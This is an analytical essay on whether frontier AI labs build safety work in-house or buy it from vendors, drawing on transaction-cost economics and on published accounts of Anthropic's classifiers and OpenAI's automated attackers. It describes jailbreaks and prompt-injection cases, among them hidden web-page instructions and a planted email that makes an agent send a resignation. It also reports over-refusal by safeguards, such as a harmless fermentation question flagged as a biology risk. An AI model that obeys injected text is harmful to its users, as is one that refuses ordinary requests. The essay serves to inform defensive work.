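# Will frontier AI labs build their safety and robustness work in-house or buy it from outside firms?

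## What safety work could a lab buy, and from whom?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety work includes training a model to refuse certain requests, attacking it to see whether the training holds, and trying to persuade governments and customers that the remaining risk is tolerable. A lab can give any of these jobs to its own staff or to outside safety vendors, which include venture-funded companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Economists call this choice "make or buy". It affects more than the two parties to a contract, because a vendor can carry what it learns at one lab to the next, and people may believe an outsider's verdict on a model when they would not believe the lab's.

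At a public forum in Paris on 9 February 2025, Buck Shlegeris played a sceptical investor and asked Zico Kolter whether AI companies wouldn't rather do all their safety and robustness work in-house than deal with a third party they didn't trust. Shlegeris researches ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Kolter was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, a co-founder of the AI security vendor Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, an account from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, puts attendance at around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers.

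Kolter replied, in the transcript *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), that AI labs were the market for his firm's testing tools but "not the market for our adversarial robustness product". Robustness is a model's ability to keep to its rules when someone is trying to make it break them. Kolter expected labs to build that themselves, as "a core technology that is part of their business plan". He meant to sell the robustness product to enterprises, the companies and public bodies that use AI models without training frontier ones. Enterprises differ in what they mean by "safe". A customer-service firm, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to start writing code, which no lab would forbid in general. Shlegeris asked whether the labs would simply crush him by getting better at that too. Kolter agreed that they would get better, but he thought it was not their main priority and that customers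 might not want to depend on one company for everything.

This is a hypothesis from an interested party. Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist, and he leads the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). He was answering a pretend investor, and founders have good reason to tell investors that the largest companies will leave room for their business. The other half of his answer is harder to attribute to salesmanship, because he said the richest AI companies would not buy one of his products. Sixteen months later, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, was asked much the same question in Latent Space's podcast interview *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, and he too named only testing services. This shows that the company's account has stayed consistent, but it isn't independent confirmation. The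 hypothesis would be in doubt if labs began to ship a vendor's defences inside their own products, or if they stopped paying for tests because their own had become good enough.

### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

Much of the work on robustness concerns two kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Suppose a developer trains a homework tutor never to give finished answers. The tutor refuses when a pupil asks for the answers outright, but when he asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, it writes the play and includes the answers.

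In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare three hotels. One hotel has put an instruction on its web page, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to rank it first, and the assistant does. These attacks can work because the user's request and the hotel's page both reach the model as text, and training only imperfectly teaches it which text to obey.

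At worst, the hotel trick leads to a disappointing weekend. Attacks like this can do more harm when they target agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf by sending mail, opening files or running code. Kolter said in Paris that he wanted an AI system to read and answer his email but could not risk it, because a stranger might send a message telling the system to forget its instructions and forward his private emails. He called this risk the single blocker to the widespread adoption of agents.

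That prediction has not held up. People adopted agents with the weakness still in them, and by mid-2026 Kolter himself was describing Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, as agents that everyone uses. Fredrikson told Latent Space that Anthropic had asked Gray Swan how well its Claude Mythos Preview model would keep to its original task after fetching text that the user does not control. He said labs used to come to the firm mostly about chat, and now come mostly about agents and the tools that agents use.

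An agent is dangerous when it reads untrusted content, can see private data and has some way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta." An email assistant does all three by design. Kolter also worries that one working trick could succeed against many users at once, because so many people rely on the same few models.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks also create different reasons to spend money. Kolter sees no conflict of interest over injection, because no company will keep an agent that occasionally uploads its financial statements, so the firms that sell agents want the problem fixed. But when a user jailbreaks a model to get help with a cyberattack, the user is satisfied and strangers bear the harm. Labs have reasons to prevent that too, though complaints from paying customers are probably not the strongest. Governments and the public are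 most likely to want outside confirmation that the safeguards work against these dangerous jailbreaks.

### Five kinds of work

Training robustness into the model itself is the safety work that requires the closest access to it. Engineers collect successful attacks, pair each with the response they wanted, and retrain the model until it gives that response. Kolter told Latent Space that most abilities improve as models grow, but that safety traditionally has not, so developers have had to train for it explicitly. This training changes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Labs guard their weights closely, so outsiders tend to offer methods, advice or analysis. Gray Swan trained a small, attack-resistant version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, and at the time of the Paris talk it was advising others on such training.

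Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has deeper access. It is one of four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an announcement of 16 November 2026. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's main objective is to monitor, debug and align training runs. The primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, it counts a little against the simple version of Kolter's hypothesis, because OpenAI has let an outside company help with work very near the core.

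A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs, outputs, or planned actions without changing the model itself. For example, it might hold back an agent's outgoing email that contains a customer's account number. Adding a guardrail doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an enterprise that rents a model can add one without asking the lab to change anything. Gray Swan sells a guardrail. Apollo Research, a company best known for testing whether models deceive their developers, sells similar tools for monitoring and controlling coding agents.

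Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For example, a lab might offer a prize to anyone who can get its shopping agent to order the wrong brand of tea. Gray Swan runs such contests and also trains models to carry out attacks automatically. The nonprofit METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, the systems that watch models for misbehaviour. Kolter argues that red teaming takes specialists because ordinary frontier models make bad attackers, since their safety training leads them to refuse. That argument for buying seems weaker given that labs also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer any request. A vendor's lasting advantage, if it has one, more likely lies in its supply of skilled human attackers and its records of what they tried.

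An assessment gives people outside the lab a conclusion about risk that they can rely on, whereas a red team gives the lab a list of flaws to fix. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a clear example. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, it published a public report.

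OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a security company since renamed Irregular) tested its o3 model before release. It was answering a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

Outside assessors sometimes review a lab's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case from the launch of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's own staff tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training, because few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment for such experiments. Outside assessors reviewed the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations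 and gave reasons for rejecting others.

Embedded assessments go deeper. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, uses the term in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for assessments by independent evaluators who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo agreed in November 2026 to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, though with narrower access than GovAI describes. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside opinions on safety and robustness would become more valuable, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

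The remaining kind is expert human data, meaning examples, test questions and judgements from people who know a subject well, for use in training and testing. For example, a pharmacist might mark a model's answers about drug interactions. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try biology scenarios they had devised on a helpful-only model, then score how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the panel was judging what the model could do, not trying to break a particular safeguard. Ready-made tests also contain expert knowledge, such as the virology test OpenAI has used from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats.

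Red-teaming contests also yield human data, which makes the distinction Kolter drew in Paris less clear. Gray Swan's contests have generated more than a million recorded attacks, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), and the company trains its own products on them. Fredrikson says the labs also get a lot of good data from the contests. A lab that pays for a test may therefore also get attack data for its own robustness training.

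| Kind of work | Plain example | Some outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training robustness into the model | Retraining a tutor on the tricks that got answers out of it | Gray Swan, Goodfire (companies) |
| Guardrails | A filter that holds back an email containing an account number | Gray Swan, Apollo Research (companies) |
| Red teaming | A prize for getting a shopping agent to order the wrong tea | Gray Swan (company), METR (nonprofit) |
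| Assessment | A public report on how risky a lab's internal models are | METR (nonprofit), Apollo Research (company), UK AI Security Institute (government) |
| Expert human data | A pharmacist marking answers about drug interactions | SecureBio (nonprofit), specialists whom the lab recruits directly |

The labels in the last column can change. Apollo Research was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. It explained that market demand for its research and testing was growing fast, and that it thought it could not meet this demand at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It set up a separate product team at the same time.

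"Buy" also has to include some unpaid work. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, but some decline payment. Giving an unpaid assessor access to an unreleased model still has many of the drawbacks of a purchase. The lab's staff spend time on the assessor, outsiders see things that competitors would like to see, and the findings may be unwelcome.

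## When does it pay to make something rather than buy it?

A lab that hires an outside firm bears costs that don't appear on the firm's invoice, including staff time, exposure to outsiders and unwelcome findings. Economists call these transaction costs, meaning the costs of using a market instead of doing the work oneself. They also include finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work, as well as the risk that the supplier takes advantage of the buyer. The idea came from trying to explain why companies exist.

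### Why anyone has employees

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone would set up an organisation in which managers give orders if prices coordinate production so well. Economists of the 1930s usually described production in terms of prices. If one use of steel pays better than another, steel moves there without anyone ordering it to. Coase pointed out that this description doesn't apply inside a firm, where a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because wages have changed.

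Coase argued that making something can pay because buying it on the market has costs of its own. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A single long-term contract saves some of that trouble, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what he will want in a year. So he writes the contract in general terms and settles the details later, which makes the seller something close to an employee. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, because a buyer of goods can specify most of what he wants in advance.

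Much safety work is a service of this kind. Suppose a lab signs a one-year contract in January for a vendor to attack its chatbot. In April the lab releases an agent that can spend money, which has to be tested with quite different attacks. A team of employees can switch to the new attacks the same morning, whereas the vendor may want to renegotiate.

Coase also explained why one enormous firm doesn't do everything. He argued that each extra activity costs more to organise than the last, and that managers make more mistakes as the activities become less alike. A firm therefore grows until doing one more thing itself would cost as much as buying it. Running a panel of virologists has little in common with training neural networks, which gives a lab some reason to leave the panel to an outside firm.

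Governments can influence whether firms make something or buy it. Coase's example was a sales tax, which applies to trade between two firms but not to the same transfer within one firm, and so encourages firms to do more for themselves. A law that accepted only outside testers' results would instead push labs to buy testing.

### Hold-up

Economists can find a transaction cost to explain almost anything after the fact. Williamson (2009) acknowledged this problem in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, and set out features of a transaction that should predict in advance whether a firm will make something or buy it. The most important is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses its value outside one trading relationship.

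Suppose a vendor spends eight months building a replica of one lab's internal tools so that it can test the lab's agents in realistic surroundings. The lab could choose among six vendors before the work began, but now only one has the replica. The lab can demand a lower price because no other lab would buy the replica, and the vendor can demand a higher one if a launch is three weeks away and nobody else could test in time. Economists call this hold-up. Knowledge can create the same problem, because what a tester learns in a year about how one lab's systems fail is worth much less anywhere else.

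None of this does much harm while events follow the contract. Uncertainty makes it harmful, because something important may happen that the contract doesn't cover, and the two sides may haggle over who should gain from it instead of adapting. If one firm owns both sides, it can decide what to do. Williamson therefore expected firms to buy generic things on the market, and to make things that require specific investments and are liable to serious disturbances. He counted more than 800 empirical tests of the theory by 2006 and said they broadly supported it.

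The theory's third variable, frequency, is less helpful. In *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, Klein (2006) found at least three meanings of the word in the literature, not all of them compatible. Frequent need might also favour either making or buying. If the same two parties trade repeatedly, a vendor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to behave well this year, so repeat business can partly substitute for ownership. But a lab that needs attacks run every day can also keep a full-time team busy, which favours an in-house team.

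Ownership also has drawbacks for a lab, because a supplier that keeps its profits generally has a stronger incentive to work hard than a department on salary. Williamson thought a buyer could not preserve that incentive by leaving the acquired firm alone and stepping in only when that helps, because nobody can enforce the promises involved. The new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits towards itself. The staff of the acquired firm may look after its assets less carefully, and the owner will discover the neglect late and struggle to prove it.

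The parties can sometimes reduce specificity instead, at some loss of performance. Our vendor might skip the replica and test the agent through the interface that paying customers use. The vendor would miss problems that arise only inside the lab, but it could reuse most of its test equipment for the next client.

### Information is awkward to sell

A red team sells information, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in such sales. Buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose a vendor finds a sentence that makes a model ignore its rules. If the vendor shows the sentence to the lab's engineers before the lab pays, they can start fixing the problem immediately. If the vendor refuses, they can't tell whether the trick is new or one they have already dealt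 with.

Arrow suggested that a buyer might rely on the average value of similar information in the past. For red teaming, that would favour vendors with a track record, and contracts that pay for weeks of work or offer prizes on a published scale. An in-house team avoids the problem of pricing each finding, because the lab pays its members a salary whether or not a particular finding is new.

Secrets can leak from the lab to the vendor as well. Arrow argued that no legal protection can make information fully ownable, because using it reveals some of it and people take what they know to their next job. A lab's own employees change jobs too, so keeping the work in-house doesn't eliminate the risk.

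When an invention is easy to copy, much of the profit goes to whoever owns what Teece calls complementary assets, such as experience in selling and servicing the product. His *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, uses the CAT scanner as an example. The British company EMI developed the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973, but lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Competitors could work out the essential features from the machine itself, and two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had the experience EMI lacked in selling medical equipment to hospitals and servicing it.

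A vendor that invents a better way to train models to be robust is in much the same position as EMI. A lab could learn the essentials from a paper or a few meetings, and it already has the model, the computers and the relationship with users. This may be one reason for vendors to sell tests and advice rather than training methods.

Teece argues that contracts work well if the law protects the technology and many suppliers offer the missing capability. He recommends ownership if copying is easy and the capability is both specialised and critical, because a company that contracts for something it should have built may find it has "nurtured an imitator". That warning seems to apply to a lab's training recipes, since people can easily carry them in their heads. Ponzetto (2014) finds a similar dilemma in a formal model. Where the law protects know-how poorly, a producer must either absorb its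 suppliers, who then invest less, or risk that they defect with what they have learned.

### The evidence from car parts

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, tested whether know-how leads firms to produce in-house, using 1976 data on 133 components from Ford and General Motors. Klier's (1993) doctoral thesis, *Transaction Cost Theory and Just-in-Time Manufacturing*, describes the design in detail. Monteverde and Teece counted a part as "made" if the carmaker produced at least 80% of its supply. The companies kept their development costs private, so to gauge how much specialised knowledge each part involved, Monteverde and Teece asked a design engineer at one of the carmakers to rate the engineering effort behind it on a ten-point scale. A second engineer's ratings agreed fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.8.

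They then estimated how the rating affected the chance that the carmaker made the part itself, controlling for the company, whether the part was generic, and which system of the car it belonged to. Parts that took more engineering effort were more likely to be made in-house, as the theory predicts.

A rating of effort only roughly measures know-how that a supplier could exploit. The result could also arise if carmakers were simply better at organising production of the parts they had worked hard to design. A later study of a naval shipbuilder by Scott Masten and colleagues, reviewed by Klier, lends this explanation some support. The study used figures for the cost of managing work internally and found that specialised skills favoured making mainly because they lowered that cost, not because they made buying more expensive. An earlier study of 118 car parts by Masten and colleagues had found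 that specialised knowledge predicted in-house production, while specialised equipment did not.

Equipment may matter less to the choice between making and buying, because a firm can own the equipment and have another firm do the work. American carmakers often owned the tools and dies that an independent supplier used to make their parts. A lab can do something similar by keeping a model on its own machines and letting outside staff work on it there. The lab then controls the weights, but it can't control what the outside staff remember.

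When American carmakers adopted Japanese "just-in-time" methods, with small stocks and frequent deliveries, they worked much more closely with fewer suppliers, yet in many cases they bought more from outside. A simple reading of the theory would predict more ownership, but a supplier can know a customer's business deeply and remain a separate firm. Using new data from the three big American manufacturers, Klier found that the degree of mutual commitment helped explain whether they made or bought. In his interpretation, threats of hold-up become less believable when each side depends heavily on the other.

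Frésard, Hoberg and Phillips (2017), in *Vertical Acquisitions, Integration and the Boundaries of the Firm*, studied acquisitions across many industries. They found that firms in research-intensive industries were less likely to integrate vertically, while firms in industries with patented innovation were more likely to. They think companies with unfinished ideas stay separate to keep their incentive to invest in those ideas. Most methods for securing AI models are still unfinished, so a lab that brought all this work in-house might get less of it.

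### What a specialist saves

Most of the theory so far gives reasons to make, but the main reason to buy is that a specialist can spread a fixed cost over many customers. In *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Stigler (1951) built a theory of which functions a firm performs around Adam Smith's principle about specialisation. As a market grows, it can support companies that perform just one function.

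Every number in the following example is invented. A test programme costs F = $20 million a year to maintain, whoever runs it, and n = 5 labs could share it. A lab that builds its own programme pays the full $20 million. If a vendor runs one programme and divides the cost equally, each lab pays F/n, or $4 million. Leaving out the vendor's margin, buying therefore saves

F − F/n = F(1 − 1/n) = $16 million a year.

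The lab must also weigh the risk that the vendor leaks something valuable. Let p be the extra chance of a leak each year from using a vendor rather than the lab's own staff, and let L be the damage from a leak. Buying is better when the expected yearly loss, p × L, is below $16 million. If a leak would cost $2 billion, the break-even value of p is $16 million divided by $2 billion, or 0.8% a year. A lab that estimates p at 1% should build, while one that estimates it at 0.5% should buy.

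If a vendor also adds a profit margin equal to a fraction m of its costs, each lab pays (1 + m)F/n, and the saving shrinks to F(1 − (1 + m)/n). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly saving from buying | Break-even chance of a $2 billion leak |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: $20 million programme, five labs, no margin | $16 million | 0.8% |
| Only two labs share | $10 million | 0.5% |
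| Twenty labs share | $19 million | 0.95% |
| The programme costs $5 million | $4 million | 0.2% |
| The programme costs $100 million | $80 million | 4% |
| The vendor adds a 50% margin | $14 million | 0.7% |
| The vendor adds a 100% margin | $12 million | 0.6% |
| The vendor must rebuild half the programme for each lab | $8 million | 0.4% |

The second customer makes the largest difference because it halves each lab's bill. Going from five customers to twenty saves each lab only another $3 million, and the total saving can never exceed the $20 million the lab would have spent on its own. The vendor's margin matters less than one might expect. With five customers, the vendor would have to charge five times its costs before the saving disappeared. The last row is another case of asset specificity, in which the vendor has no advantage over the lab because it can't reuse the work.

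Most of these changes shift the break-even chance of a leak by a factor of about two, but the damage a leak would do can shift it by a factor of a thousand. If the vendor sees only what any customer can see, a leak might cost $20 million, and buying would be cheaper unless the chance of a leak in a given year exceeded 80%. If the vendor sees enough to help a competitor catch up, a leak might cost $20 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.08%. I expect a lab's decision to depend mostly on what the vendor needs to see, and much less on the vendor's price.

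This calculation leaves out what a specialist vendor learns from its other customers. A vendor that tests five labs' models sees attacks that no single lab has seen, and when an attack works on one lab's model, it can quickly try it on the others. If that makes its findings worth an extra $10 million a year to each lab, the base-case saving rises to $26 million and the break-even chance to 1.3%. But this learning is partly the same thing as a leak, because in both cases the vendor carries knowledge from one customer to the next. A contract that forbids the vendor to reuse anything therefore also removes much of the reason to hire it.

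A shared supplier may also fail to appear even when everyone would gain from one. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, formally modeled Stigler's argument and found that coordination failures can prevent an efficient division of work between firms and suppliers. In the example, the first lab to sign would have to cover the whole $20 million until others joined and would also bear the risk of a leak, so each lab might sensibly wait for another to go first. Investors or charitable funders can solve this problem by paying the vendor's early costs.

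### Work nobody can check, and harm to strangers

The calculation assumes that the lab gets the same tests whether it makes or buys them. But when a red team reports no serious flaws, the model may be robust or the team may have missed them. A buyer who can't tell which is true will pay a careful vendor no more than a careless one, which is another form of Arrow's average-value problem. Careful vendors then have a reason to do less careful work or leave the market.

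Labs can check a vendor's work to some extent. They can plant a known weakness and see whether the vendor finds it, or give two vendors the same model and compare their results. These checks cost money, and they work better for known kinds of attack than for new ones. Employees can be careless too, but a manager can watch them work and doesn't have to rely on a final report. A lab may also be content with a lenient tester, which is especially a problem with outside assessors.

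The other complication is that a lab may neither make nor buy a safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $30 million a year to make and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If $90 million of that harm would fall on strangers, the safeguard is worth only $10 million to the lab, so the lab won't make it or even buy it from a vendor for $12 million. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality.

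In a later paper (1960), Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the people at risk and the company could agree on the efficient amount of protection. Williamson stresses that the real lesson was to study a world where bargaining is costly. The future victims of a cyberattack don't know who they are, so they can hardly negotiate with a lab beforehand. The lab's customers won't fully represent them, because a jailbreak mostly harms other people. Competition among vendors can make safety cheaper, but only liability, regulation or conscience will make a lab take the other $90 million into account.

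### A limited budget for safety

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit that Shlegeris runs, looks at the same shortfall from inside the lab. In its model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can either invent techniques that reduce risk with less loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice.

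Redwood describes two situations where this might be true. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks, but people who do care have some influence over it. For instance, employees might threaten to resign, and the developer might agree to changes up to a certain cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick those that improve safety the most within that limit.

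Redwood explains that the account fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A developer that wants to calm its critics will choose the cheapest measures that do so. Outside assessors who have to convince a particular audience will concentrate on what they can justify to it, and the developer will concentrate on that too. A law may require a specific safeguard that legislators chose years earlier. In principle, a legal limit on total risk would restore the efficient trade-off, but Redwood doubts that governments will set one. It expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI systems seizing control, and thinks that any government that believed this would do something far more drastic.

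Redwood expects that developers will sometimes have a fixed budget and sound beliefs, and will sometimes be under outside pressure. In the first case, a developer will buy from a vendor that reduces risk more cheaply than its own staff can. In the second, it may instead buy a test or certificate that critics recognise, even if a dull internal fix would prevent more harm. Large payments to safety vendors are therefore weak evidence that a lab has become safer.

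### Make or buy: five predictions

Labs will probably do their own robustness training, because the know-how changes with each model and a leaked recipe could directly help a competitor. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is consistent with this prediction, but it would be wrong if labs began handing whole training runs to vendors.

It also pays for a lab to **make** its own guardrails, though this is less certain because filters need less access than training does, and a vendor can sell much the same software to everyone. But a lab already has the attack records, the user traffic and the engineers who know the model's weaknesses, so building its own filter costs it much less than the full F. An enterprise has few of these, so it should usually buy.

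Labs should do some red teaming themselves and buy the specialised part. A lab that attacks its unreleased models every day has enough work for its own team and a lot to lose from a leak. Skilled human attackers are harder to keep busy at one lab, and they are useful partly because of their experience elsewhere. Labs can also postpone some outside tests until a model is public, when there is less left to leak. If automated attackers improve until human contests stop finding anything new, the share of red teaming that labs buy should shrink.

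Labs have a clear reason to buy assessment from outside firms, or to let in an outside assessor who declines payment. A lab can run the same tests itself, but it can't provide an outsider's opinion of the results. Much of the harm an assessor might uncover would fall on people outside the lab, so how much assessment the lab buys will depend on whether governments, customers or its own staff insist on an outside opinion.

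Labs should buy most expert human data. A pharmacist's knowledge is equally useful to different labs, many people can supply it, and each of them needs to see only a few questions. A lab can also inspect a sample before ordering more, which makes Arrow's paradox less of a problem. It has more reason to keep its choice of questions and scoring rules private, since a competitor could learn from them what the lab is trying to teach its models.

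## Why do labs build their own safeguards?

The theory predicts that labs will do their own robustness training and build their own guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Their published accounts show how much access to a model an outside firm would need, and how often, to do this work for them.

### What ties robustness to the model

Suppose a lab learns that an email can trick its browser agent into forwarding the user's tax documents. A filter that looks for the wording of that email will miss an attack that is worded differently, so the lab's engineers train the agent on many such emails until it ignores them. An outside firm without access to the model's weights can't do this training. It can only supply attacks as training data, which the lab's staff must then use to make the agent robust.

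Robustness also competes with helpfulness, since a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave says he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and its safeguards flagged the question as a biology risk and switched him to a weaker model. When safeguards get in the way of harmless requests, the lab loses customers and the vendor hired to stop attacks doesn't, so the lab will want to decide for itself how much to refuse. Gleave thinks such wide safety margins can't work for hacking, because malicious code can look much like ordinary system software, and the labs' revenue comes from coding agents.

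Labs have to repeat robustness work for each new model, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company has used automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3. A vendor doing this work would need access to each model while it was still secret.

The last reason labs build their own safeguards is that they have better data. Engineers need to run a safeguard on real conversations to find out how often it refuses harmless requests, and users shared those conversations with the lab, not with a vendor. Engineers also need a model that will write dangerous answers, so that they can teach a filter to recognize them. Outsiders can use public collections of chats and remove the refusals from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the lab already has better conversations and a better model.

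### Anthropic's filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guardrails that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. The rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

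A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers under each heading, and another model discards any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and disguises some of them as jailbreaks, so that the filters learn to recognise the same content in many forms. The helpful-only model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic took its examples of harmless text from outside contractors instead of its users' conversations.

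Anthropic used these examples to train two filters, both adapted language models. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer while Claude is writing it, estimates after every word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

The first version was robust but much too strict. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs prize schemes for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden question in a field. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure based partly on self-reported time. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the filters also blocked about 44% of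 ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no lab could tolerate in a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model that relied on its refusal training. With the filters, 4.4% succeeded, according to a later summary by Anthropic. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

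Robustness may not have to be built into the main model's weights. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the contest's queries, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding both filters cut the success rate to 0.5%. Most of the protection came from these filters, which are separate models that only read text and which a vendor could in principle have supplied.

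Anthropic's next system would have been much harder to buy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing showed attackers could get past filters that judged the question and the answer separately. Anthropic replaced them with one filter that judges both together, which worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic then had a cheap filter screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to an expensive one.

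In the final version, the low-compute filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes internally as it writes, so running it takes almost no extra computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word, while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. A vendor that sees only text can't build such a probe, and Anthropic has to fit a new one to each model it wants to protect.

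| Version | Running cost (older filters = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious flaws found by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

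An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got six or more of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the usual detail. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to handle Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The fall in cost is the most impressive result, because it means a lab can afford to leave the filter on. The other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The new rate is only about a third lower than that of the older design as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues.

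The last row of the table also depends on a single serious flaw, found in 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been no more robust than the oldest one, that many attempts would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably more robust, but finding one more flaw would have doubled its failure rate.

Anthropic made the safeguard, but outsiders did much of the attacking. The American and British government institutes and FAR.AI attacked later versions, and staff at Haize Labs, an AI testing company, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Experts working outside the prize scheme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although nobody in the scheme had. A report from the first contest exposed a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer.

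### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has also brought some of the attacking in-house. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how it trained language models to attack other models using reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The attacking models earned a reward for attacks that worked and differed from their previous ones.

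A year later the company applied the idea to the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an attacker model writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the instruction and tries again, repeating this several times before it settles on a final attack. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to repeat successful attacks.

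In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model.

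OpenAI says its advantages over outside attackers are access to the model's internals, knowledge of its own defences, and computing power. Records of the agent's reasoning are especially useful because OpenAI doesn't show them to outsiders. An outside attacker usually learns only that an attempt failed, while OpenAI's attacker can see how close the agent came to following the attacker's instructions and why it didn't.

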